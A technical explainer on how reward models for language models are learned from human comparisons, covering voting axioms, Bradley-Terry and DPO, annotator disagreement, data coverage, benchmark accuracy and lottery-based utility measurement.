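Unanimity is a more useful requirement when there are only a few voters, because hundreds of annotators rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy apply it mainly to training with written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. If one reply is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, it should get a higher reward.

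Rewards can instead depart slightly from the linear formula. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate adjustment to each reply's reward and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both axioms. Suppose three replies have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of their six rankings, but small adjustments make the other four possible. If the majorities form a cycle, the method overrides enough majority preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one.

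The total adjustment measures how far the axioms move the rewards from a linear formula. A new reply has no adjustment, so only the linear part can score it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a method that penalises the linear part's mistakes. On a real data set with labels from individual annotators, this method violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

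Some developers skip the reward model and use comparisons to adjust the language model directly. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) studies two such methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities. Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in a head-to-head vote, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If this penalty is small, NLHF would produce reply *a* almost every time in the 60–40 example.

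But Holliday and colleagues prove that when the penalty is below a certain level, NLHF violates monotonicity, so a reply can become less likely after someone moves it up in their ranking. DPO never violates monotonicity, but it does violate positive involvement, the principle that adding someone who ranks a reply first shouldn't hurt that reply. NLHF's result can also depend on the order in which developers use two batches of feedback, while DPO's does not. These findings treat each reply separately, so they leave out how training on one reply affects similar ones.

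### Does ordinary training already respect majorities?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They note that usually at most one person labels each pair, so the recorded share who prefer one option to the other is either 0% or 100%. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the majority axiom under this condition.

If the data include every pair once, this holds because a reply's Borda score is the share of rivals it beats, so the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. But each "majority" is then just one person's choice. In the 60–40 example, if a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, reply a beats both rivals in 36% of data sets, b beats both in 40%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The fit therefore respects the majorities in the data, which often differ from those in the population.

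The result is also less relevant when a reward model generalises across similar replies. If many pairs resemble a and b, about 60% of their labels will favour the reply that resembles a. A network that can't distinguish these pairs will fit the average, as if 60% of people had voted for a over b.

When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest keeping only the majority's answer before fitting. With enough people per pair, this ranks *a* first in the 60–40 example. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent AI developers already do this because they regard minority answers as noise. When people really disagree, this method discards the size of the minority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

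Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, prove a consistency result for pooling the rankings of people who differ. Each person ranks some of the items, perhaps only two, and the estimator picks the ranking that disagrees least with their pooled pairwise judgements. As the number of people grows, the share of pairs it ranks wrongly converges to zero, provided the data cover the pairs well enough. The theorem allows some items to appear more often than others and people's error rates to vary widely.

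However, the theorem assumes that there is one true ranking and that everyone satisfies the better-than-chance condition for it. People may differ in how careful they are, but nobody can consistently prefer the item that the true ranking puts lower. The 40% who rank a last therefore violate the assumption.

The estimator can still give a stable answer in such cases. If randomly chosen people judge each pair, the expected agreement depends only on the average choice probabilities, so in the 60–40 example the estimator converges to a ≻ b ≻ c. Majorities favour this ranking, but not everyone shares it.

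### What agreement rates can reveal

Developers often measure disagreement by how frequently two people choose the same reply from a pair. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported a rate of about 73% among the labelers who produced their training data. At least three very different situations would give this figure:

- Everyone has the same preference and errs on 16% of pairs.
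- Nobody errs, but every pair splits people 84 to 16.
- Nobody errs, and people agree completely on 46% of pairs but split evenly on the rest.

A larger sample will average out the errors in the first case, but in the other two it only measures the split more precisely.

Disagreement appears widespread in a more recent data set, OpenAI's CoVal. Holliday and colleagues found that in 1,320 of its 1,399 sets of preferences (94%), the replies could not be divided into a better and a worse group without someone preferring a reply from the worse group to one from the better. But one careless answer can be enough to rule out a division, so with many people per question this would often happen even if they all had the same values.

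*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that people disagree most on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts if the disagreement is noise. This is weak evidence for noise if the analyst judges closeness from the pooled votes, because a pair also looks close when the vote is tied between one half of the population that strongly prefers x and another half that strongly prefers y.

Asking people the same question twice is more informative. If they share a preference and err independently on 16% of pairs, they agree with their own earlier answers 73% of the time, as often as they agree with one another. If they never err, they always give the same answer both times. So when people agree with themselves much more often than with others, random error can't explain all the disagreement.

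An analyst can also compare one person's answers to different questions. In the 60–40 example, everyone who prefers b to a also prefers c to a. If everyone instead ranked a first and erred independently on 40% of comparisons involving a, 60% of those who picked b over a would still pick a over c. This test requires a record of who gave each answer, which reward models don't normally use.

A difference in values and a stable bias, such as the overvaluing of cautious wording described earlier, both produce consistent answers, so neither test can tell them apart.

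## Do reward models trained on human comparisons meet the theorems' sampling and model conditions?

Even if a single unbiased person answered every question, removing the problems of bias and pooling, reward-model training would still break most of the other assumptions of Theorem 2. Some of these violations do little harm, but others can produce a wrong ordering that more data of the same kind won't correct.

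### Training pairs cover only part of the space

Theorem 2 requires full support, which means every region of X must have some chance of appearing in a question. Developers instead collect replies from a few existing language models, so replies that none of these models would write never appear in a question.

Suppose that the replies to a prompt differ only in length, from 0 to 1,000 words. The person's ideal length is 600 words, and they prefer whichever reply is closer to it. The preference class allows any ideal length from 0 to 1,000. If the models never write more than 600 words, the person always picks the longer reply, so every ideal length from 600 to 1,000 fits all their answers. The estimator could return 1,000 no matter how many comparisons there are, and this estimate would rank every held-out pair from the same models correctly.

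Training a language model on this estimate would push its replies towards 1,000 words, though the person likes that length no better than 200 words. More generally, Liu, Shi and Sun describe how optimisation changes which replies the language model produces and favours those whose reward the reward model overestimates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons.

Full support is not always necessary. In the disc, options near the centre are enough, but only if the preference follows the same direction everywhere.

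#### What links one reward to another

If each item on a list has its own reward, comparisons determine the gap between two items only when a chain of comparisons links them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that if such chains link all the items, the comparisons determine every reward once we fix the sum of the rewards. If the items fall into two unlinked groups, we can add any constant to all the rewards in one group without changing the choice probabilities for any compared pair. Most replies in reward-model data appear in only one comparison, so the choices alone order only the pairs that people judged.

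The network's generalisation supplies the missing links between replies, because one comparison affects the scores of all replies with similar features. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for the case where choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. With n comparisons, the typical error in the estimated reward gaps of the training pairs is at most of order √(d/n). The bound doesn't cover differences that never occur in those pairs. For example, if no two compared replies differed in whether they cited sources, the weight on citations could be anything.

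A reward model also has to learn the size of the gaps mostly by generalising, because a single choice shows only which reply is better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) adds signals of preference strength, such as response times, and compares them only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% of the data.

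#### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four options in which, because of poor coverage, picking the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the sample.

For a simpler example, suppose people have compared a with b thousands of times, but c with a only once. If c is worse than a but happened to win, maximum likelihood gives c the highest reward, and further comparisons of a and b don't change that. Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means choosing the option that looks best after allowing for the uncertainty in its reward. In their four-option problem, the loss then shrinks like 1/√n.

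Pessimism needs good coverage of only the best options, a much weaker condition than full support, but it guarantees a good choice rather than a correct ordering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. Liu, Shi and Sun survey later methods that average several reward models or subtract a measure of uncertainty from the reward.

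Two recent findings suggest that the source of the replies matters in practice. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models systematically overrate replies from certain language models, compared with how those models do in human votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF can work much worse when the reward model and the language model being trained come from different model families, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score.

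### Text is discrete

A preference over a discrete set of options, such as a finite list, can't be locally strict, because the pair (x, x) has no near neighbours. Replies are strings of characters, which form a discrete set, so Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply to them directly, however sensible the person's preference is.

One way around this is to treat the possible replies as a finite list and use the results for rankings, but those results are useful only if the comparisons include most of the items on the list. If a language model builds its replies from a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 fragments each, and almost none of them will appear in a comparison.

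The other way is to replace each reply with its features and apply Theorem 2 to preferences over the continuous feature space. This requires replies with the same features to be equally good. It also requires continuity, so if x is strictly better than y, replies with features close enough to x's must be better than y too. A proof with one wrong sign reads much like a correct proof, so the network must learn features that distinguish the two.

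Even then, the theorem applies only approximately, because a finite number of possible replies cannot fill a continuous region. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and replies usually lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole feature space. The analyst could take that surface as X, but the theorem's guarantee would then not cover replies off the surface.

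### What the conditions require of a neural network

Chambers and colleagues' first way to construct a suitable preference class requires a compact set of continuous utility functions that all represent locally strict preferences. A network of fixed size with continuous units and a cap on its weights gives a compact set if the features stay within a closed and bounded region. Without the cap, or if developers use larger networks as their data grow, the rewards can become increasingly jagged, like the zigzag preferences that converge to total indifference.

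Local strictness is harder to satisfy. If all the weights in the last layer are zero, every reply gets the same reward, so the class includes total indifference. Excluding networks with flat regions doesn't help, because the remaining class may not be closed. For example, let an option be a number x between −1 and 1, and let the reward be x when x ≥ 0 and εx when x < 0. For any positive ε, this reward increases with x, but as ε shrinks to zero, it converges to a reward that is flat for negative x.

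The minimum-disagreement estimator would favor such flat regions because it never counts a tie as a contradiction. This matters less in ordinary training, where the Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is about 0.69, the same as for a 50% prediction, and ranking the pair correctly gives a lower loss.

The theorem also describes the limit as data accumulate while the model class stays fixed, and reward models are far from that limit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained networks with up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million comparisons, or up to about 300 parameters per comparison. A network of that size could probably memorise many of the mistakes in its data. Developers usually limit this by going through the data only once, although Malik and colleagues found that more passes can help. The recovery theorems don't explain why such networks generalise as well as they do.

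### When the true preference is outside the class

If no preference in the class matches the person's, the minimum-disagreement estimator still favours those that agree best with the person's choices on average. Chambers and colleagues take this average over the sampling distribution, so the estimate depends on which pairs the analyst asks about.

In this version of the earlier example, the person who likes 600-word replies best always chooses the reply they prefer, but the class contains only two preferences, "longer is better" and "shorter is better". Both reply lengths in each pair are uniformly distributed over the range shown.

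| Reply lengths in the comparisons | Agreement with "longer" | Agreement with "shorter" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–600 words | 100% | 0% | Longer |
| 0–1,000 words | 68% | 32% | Longer |
| 400–1,000 words | 22% | 78% | Shorter |

The same person's error-free answers lead to opposite estimates, and more data makes each estimate more certain. A Bradley-Terry fit also depends on the sampling distribution, as we saw with the three chatbot replies. The natural remedy is to sample the kinds of replies the reward model will later score, but training the language model changes those replies.

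A pattern in the contradictions can show that the class is wrong, but their number alone can't. In the second row, every pair that contradicts "longer is better" includes a reply of more than 600 words, whereas random errors would also occur among shorter replies. Such a pattern is much harder to find when there are thousands of features.

Style seems to cause a similar problem in real reward models. The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct reply to an incorrect one when their styles vary. Liu and colleagues report that one earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 92% when style favoured the correct reply but 54% when it favoured the incorrect one. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 97% and 87%, so better data can remove much of the effect.

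### Comparisons that depend on one another

Theorem 2 also assumes that the analyst draws every option independently and that mistakes on different questions are independent. In reward-model data, both replies in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so they are not drawn independently.

Developers often save effort by asking an annotator to rank several replies and then splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of seven replies gives 21 pairs, but if the annotator misjudges one reply, up to six pairs can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the split pairs still recovers the reward if the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Fitting whole rankings is more efficient in large samples.

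Minimum disagreement also works under this kind of dependence if the number of independently drawn prompts keeps growing, but correlated answers are less informative than the same number of independent ones. If m answers have a correlation of c with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be if they were independent. With 21 pairs and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 7, so the 21 answers are only as informative as three independent ones.

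Using the same annotators repeatedly causes a different problem. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers x to y and a developer hires 20 people from it at random. There is a 13% chance that most of the 20 prefer y, and asking the same people more questions won't reduce that chance.

#### When earlier answers determine later questions

Human answers are expensive, so developers want to ask the most informative questions. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that, under the Bradley-Terry model, these are comparisons in which the replies have very different features and the outcome is hard to predict.

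Choosing questions based on earlier answers can make the minimum-disagreement estimator fail. Suppose the analyst in the disc example always asks about a pair that splits the remaining arc of possible directions in half, and keeps the half that fits the answer. A single mistake removes the true direction, and all later questions only divide an arc that doesn't contain it. Some direction in that arc always fits every answer, including the mistaken ones, so the estimator never recovers the true direction. If the person errs on 20% of questions, the chance that their first ten answers are all correct is only 11%.

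The analyst can reduce this risk by asking each question several times before narrowing the arc. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing replies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs covered poorly. This avoids the problem because it uses the earlier questions but not the answers, so mistakes can't affect which questions come next.

Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues found comparisons that their reward model got wrong according to human labels, then retrieved similar comparisons for language models to label. They later used their models to filter a much larger collection. In one version, they also trained on the 14 million discarded comparisons after reversing their labels. Both the choice of comparisons and the labels therefore depended on earlier estimates, so Theorem 2's guarantee does not apply.

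Adding the reversed comparisons still raised accuracy on held-out human votes from 77.3% to 79.8%. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the initial model. For these data, bad labels seem to have been a bigger problem than dependence, although filtering with models could reinforce any bias the models share.

### How accurately do reward models rank human comparisons?

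The largest test described here, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Arena. Each vote compares replies from two of 20 language models. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the reply the person chose above the other, so guessing would be right half the time.

Other tests are smaller or more specialised. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on 891 votes with a clear winner, divided into coding, mathematics and two more general categories. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports the accuracy of three language models trained as judges on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses votes on pairs of short stories.

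| Human comparisons | Reward models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,038 Arena votes | Eight open models that preceded Skywork-Reward-V2 | 59–64% |
| The same Arena votes | The two best Skywork-Reward-V2 models | 77–80% |
| 891 votes in four categories | A public model | 57–71% |
| The same 891 votes | A proprietary model | 72–88% |
| HelpSteer3 | Three judges with 7 billion parameters | 61–69% |
| Story votes | One evaluator | 79% |

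No reward model can predict every vote, because people disagree. The labelers in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, a perfect model could predict between 73% and 84% of individual votes, with the low end if the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs and the high end if it is spread evenly. If Arena voters agree about as often, the best models are close to that limit.

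We need an assumption about the voters to convert accuracy into errors in the ordering. If they all had the same preferences and erred on 16% of pairs, a reward model with 64% accuracy would misrank about 29% of pairs, and one with 80% accuracy would misrank about 6%. If their preferences differ, no single ordering is correct for all of them.

Accuracy is higher when the labels come from an AI system. *VRM* (2026) reports 92% on UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the preferences. This score measures how well one model predicts another's labels, which may be more consistent than those of thousands of voters.

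Other popular benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model recognises a correct or appropriate reply. In most RewardBench 2 categories, the model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84%, but only 66% on following precise instructions. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% on the original RewardBench and 76% on RM-Bench for a model that lists the important differences between two replies before judging them. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had already reached 96% and 93%.

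All these scores apply only to replies like those in the test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that its 79% score measures agreement on the original stories, not on what a language model writes after training against the evaluator.

#### Why tuned language models rank pairs worse

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reported a much lower figure in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They found that most language models trained on preferences ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common data sets. But they counted a pair as correct if the model was at least as likely to write the preferred reply as the rejected one, which is different from giving the preferred reply a higher reward.

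The two measures differ because training starts from a model that already finds some replies much more likely than others. Let c be the preferred reply, d the rejected one, and α the share of people who prefer c. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and training is perfect, then

P(c) / P(d) = [P₀(c) / P₀(d)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β),

where P₀ is the probability under the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose that c starts out 1,000 times less likely than d, perhaps because it is longer, and that 80% of people prefer it. With β = 0.5, perfect training makes c only 16 times more likely relative to d, so the model still ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, the factor is about a million, and the ranking reverses.

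This doesn't account for the whole shortfall. On one data set, four tuned models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, whereas perfect training would have given 93–99% for typical values of β. Adjusting for length raised the models' accuracy to 53–54%. Chen, Malladi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Direct Preference Optimization, which rarely corrected pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. A language model's probabilities can therefore rank many pairs wrongly even if a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranks them well.

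## Is a correct ordering enough for an AI system to act on?

A correct ordering is enough if each action has a known outcome and the system only has to pick the best one. If outcomes are uncertain, or if one change to the system affects its answers to many requests, the system also needs a measure of how much better one option is than another.

### Picking the best option

As Sun and colleagues argue, picking the best reply requires only a correct ordering of the replies. Developers use this in best-of-N sampling, where they draw N replies to a prompt and keep the one with the highest estimated reward.

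Estimated orderings are never exactly right, but the errors that the recovery theorems allow do little harm here. Suppose the estimates ≽ₙ converge to ≽*, and xₙ is the best option in a fixed compact set according to ≽ₙ. Then xₙ ≽ₙ y for every y in the set, so by the definition of convergence, any limit x of these picks satisfies x ≽* y for every y. The picks therefore approach the best options. In the disc, a system whose estimate is φ degrees off picks the point furthest in the estimated direction, which has a true score of cos φ. With an 18° error, the system gets one pair in ten wrong, but the point it picks scores 0.95 out of a possible 1.

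### When outcomes are uncertain

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to repair a damaged database. The possible outcomes are full recovery (A), partial recovery (B) and total loss (C), and the person's ordering is A ≻ B ≻ C. A cautious method gives B for certain, while a riskier one gives an even chance of A or C. Here are two rewards with the same ordering:

| Reward of A, B and C | Cautious method | Riskier method (average) | Better method |
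|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 8 | 5 | Cautious |
| 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 5 | Riskier |

If the person never errs, comparisons between the three outcomes can't distinguish these rewards, so the assistant can't decide what to do from these comparisons alone. The cautious method is better exactly when B's reward is more than halfway from C's to A's.

The ordering does settle some uncertain choices. A 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C is better than an even chance of each, however large the gap between A and C. More generally, one lottery beats another if, for every level of the ordering, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at that level or above, and for some level a higher chance. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. In most interesting decisions, including the one about the database, neither lottery dominates the other.

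Training a language model raises the same problem even if each reply's quality is certain, because one set of weights has to answer every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that slightly improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2.

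No algorithm can always pick the best model from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. For example, two models may differ on two prompts, with each giving the better reply to one of them. Two developers can agree about which reply is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. They would answer every comparison the same way, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

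Same-prompt comparisons don't determine whether a constant should be added to all the rewards for one prompt. This is harmless because every model has to answer every prompt, so the constant changes every model's total equally. But the developer also needs a common unit for the reward gaps on different prompts, which these comparisons don't provide. Asking "would you rather have this medical correction or that improvement in wording?" would provide evidence about that unit, although it is also just a comparison.

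Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how large the loss can be. They describe a language model as having a set of strategies, learned in pretraining, that further training can only assign to requests. In a version of their simplest example, the model can't tell three requests apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
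|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy c is best overall but is not the best on any single request. The Borda count, and therefore a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons, ranks strategy a first. Another voting rule could choose c. But if c were worth only 0.1 on each request, it would be the worst strategy, and that rule would still choose it because the rankings would be identical.

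Zhao and colleagues prove that every training algorithm that uses only rankings has bad cases like this, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suggest this is a particular problem for reasoning. Checking and revising each step may look clumsy on easy questions and lose those comparisons, even though it does well overall.

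### How lotteries fix a scale

We can measure the gaps by asking about lotteries. Set the utility of A to 1 and the utility of C to 0. Then ask whether the person prefers B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If they are indifferent at p = 0.8, then

u(B) = 0.8 · u(A) + 0.2 · u(C) = 0.8.

If the person makes no errors, the analyst can find this point by repeatedly halving an interval. The person picks B when p is 0.5 and 0.75, then the lottery when p is 0.875, so u(B) lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Ten questions narrow the interval to less than 0.001.

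The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents the person's choices between lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because every lottery's average is multiplied by a and shifted by b, which leaves their order unchanged. No other function represents these choices through its averages, because any function that does must put B 80% of the way from C to A, so its values at A and C determine its value at B. Lottery comparisons therefore determine utility up to a shift and a positive multiple, which is enough to rank uncertain outcomes.

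The method assumes that the person ranks lotteries by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people do this if and only if their preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence. Independence means that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they still prefer it when we mix both with the same chance of a third lottery.

Lottery comparisons are still ordinal data, since each answer only identifies the better of two lotteries. They reveal gaps in value between outcomes because the ordering covers a richer set of options. When Chambers and colleagues apply their 2021 theorems to lotteries, the utilities they recover form this same scale. So an ordering alone is enough for an AI system to act on under uncertainty, provided it ranks lotteries.

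Errors in people's answers complicate the measurement. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* uses the Bradley-Terry model, with each lottery's reward equal to its average utility divided by σ, where a larger σ means noisier answers. Doubling both the utility function u and σ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the method fixes the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and of the highest at 1, then estimates σ and the utilities of the payoffs in between.

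A single question can't separate utility from noise. Suppose the payoffs are $0, $50 and $100, and 88% of the time the person picks a sure $50 over a coin flip between $0 and $100. This fits a utility of 0.7 for $50 with σ = 0.1, but also a utility of 0.9 with σ = 0.2. Changing the odds helps to separate these explanations. If the lottery gives a 90% chance of $100, the person would take the sure $50 only 12% of the time under the first explanation, but 50% of the time under the second.

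The method assumes that utility rises with money, at a decreasing rate and no faster than some fixed limit, but it doesn't assume a formula for the utility function u. The data depend only on the utilities of payoffs that appear in the lotteries, so the best-fitting function can be made of straight lines joining those points. Finding it is then a convex optimization problem. The bound on the estimation error depends on the largest gap between neighbouring payoffs, so the analyst should choose payoffs that leave no large gaps.

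### When preferences converge but utilities don't

In *Recovering utility* (2023), Chambers and colleagues show that an analyst can know the preference exactly and still fail to recover a utility function. Suppose three prizes have utilities of −1, 0 and 1. The analyst divides these by k, then adds a constant that makes the squares of the three resulting utilities sum to 1. For k = 10, the utilities are about 0.47, 0.57 and 0.67. For k = 100, they are about 0.567, 0.577 and 0.587.

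All these functions represent the same preference over lotteries. But as k grows, the three utilities converge to the same number, and equal utilities represent total indifference. Fixing the sum of squares doesn't prevent this because the analyst can still shift the utilities. Requiring them to sum to 0 as well, as in the 2021 paper, would make them −0.71, 0 and 0.71 for every k.

For money, a different normalisation works. If all payoffs lie between a and b dollars, more money is never worse, and u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, then the utilities converge whenever the estimated preferences do (Theorem 2 of *Recovering utility*). This is because u(m) is now the probability p at which the person is indifferent between m dollars for certain and a lottery that gives b dollars with probability p and a dollars otherwise. If the preferences converge, these points of indifference do too.

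The theorem also covers models of people who are unsure how likely different events are, including several in which they are especially wary of that uncertainty. In the standard model, the analyst recovers the person's beliefs about the events separately from their utility for money. However, the proof needs an agreed direction of improvement, such as more money being better than less, and chatbot replies may not have one.

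Mas-Colell proved in 1977 that, under very general conditions on the options, utilities can be assigned to preferences so that the utilities converge whenever the preferences do. But the proof doesn't give a simple way to construct this assignment, and averaging the resulting utilities won't necessarily rank lotteries as the person would.

#### A utility that contains only the ordering

For noisy choices, Chambers and colleagues use the Wald utility, which applies to options with several features. An option's Wald utility is the number t for which the person is indifferent between that option and one with every feature equal to t. Someone whose preference has direction w = (0.8, 0.6) is indifferent between a reply at (0.9, 0.2) and one at (0.6, 0.6), because both score 0.84. The first reply therefore has a Wald utility of 0.6.

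Theorem 3 guarantees that if the person picks the better option with a probability at least a fixed amount above one half, the Wald utility of the minimum-disagreement estimate converges to the true one. If the utilities are Lipschitz (they change no faster than some fixed rate) and the class has a finite VC dimension, the error with d features and n comparisons is at most of order n^(−1/(2d)). With three features, halving this bound takes 64 times as much data. If the analyst instead assumes that multiplying all the features of both options by the same number never changes their ranking, the exponent is −1/(4d), and halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. These are upper bounds, so fewer comparisons may be enough.

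The Wald utility is a normalised form of the ordering, so it doesn't measure how strongly a person feels. Two people with the same ordering have the same Wald utility, but they may disagree about risky choices. Suppose one of them values an option with Wald utility t at t, and the other values it at t². Both are offered a choice between a reply at (0.6, 0.6) for certain and a coin flip between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first takes the certain reply, because 0.6 is more than the coin flip's expected value of 0.5. The second values the certain reply at only 0.36, so takes the coin flip.

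### Choice frequencies, prices and anchors

Reward-model data contain almost no lotteries, so developers use the Bradley-Terry model to infer the gaps from choice frequencies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than error-free ones, but that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. The person in the disc errs on 20% of pairs however large the gap is, so developers can't infer the gap from that person's error rate.

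Whitfill and Slocum give a more practical objection. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are almost equal, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements almost equal rewards.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. With enough data, fitting reward gaps to these prices would identify the best model if people state their values accurately and each extra dollar is worth the same to them. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. Nobody paid, and wealthier people might name higher prices, so the researchers divided each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. This makes the scales comparable only if everyone cares about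 the replies to roughly the same degree.

In one test, people gave prices and ordinary comparisons for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for Direct Preference Optimization on the comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum trained full chatbots, the two methods produced the preferred reply about equally often, at 52% and 51%. Weighting each prompt by its stated price widened the gap to 57% against 53%. The price-trained model did worse on style, as we would expect if training concentrated on avoiding mistakes on the prompts with the highest prices.

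#### Two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, want to measure how much judgements of a reply vary, as well as its average reward. In their model, reply i's reward follows a normal distribution with mean rᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, so people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Comparisons alone therefore can't identify the level or the scale.

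The remedy is to ask two further questions about each reply, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose these correspond to rewards above τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1. If 69% of judgements call a reply acceptable and 31% call it good, the two thresholds lie half a standard deviation below and above the mean. The mean is then 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.25. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two shares, then

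s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

These anchors define the unit of reward as the distance from acceptable to good. The result is meaningful only if people apply the same standards to every prompt and the normal distribution fits.

With anchors, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 72–76% to 78–82% for models trained on one data set. However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from extra information those models provided.

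### What training does with the gaps

Best-of-N sampling on one prompt uses only the ordering, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The usual objective, which Liu, Shi and Sun set out, is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two replies start out equally likely and the penalty has a strength of 1, the ideal trained model writes the better one 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Multiplying all rewards by three preserves the ordering but has the same effect as cutting the penalty's strength to a third.

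Fang and colleagues found that three reward models trained without anchors did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. When they used the same models for reinforcement learning, two of the three soon made the language model worse. The gaps between reward scores may have been wrong, or training may have led to new kinds of replies that the reward models misjudged. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

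#### Tasks with many steps

An agent that acts over many steps receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, usually discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to the reward leave the best policies unchanged.

A well-known example is potential shaping, which assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), unrelated to the normal distribution above, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A robot might get a bonus for approaching its charger and lose it when it moves away. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting situation, which no policy can affect.

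The full set of harmless changes is larger. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every situation s and action a, with equality exactly when a was optimal under R. Here Ψ(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn from s onwards under R′. The condition lets the gaps change a great deal, as long as the best actions stay best. It also describes what remains unknown to someone who infers a reward by watching an agent act optimally, a result that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives too.

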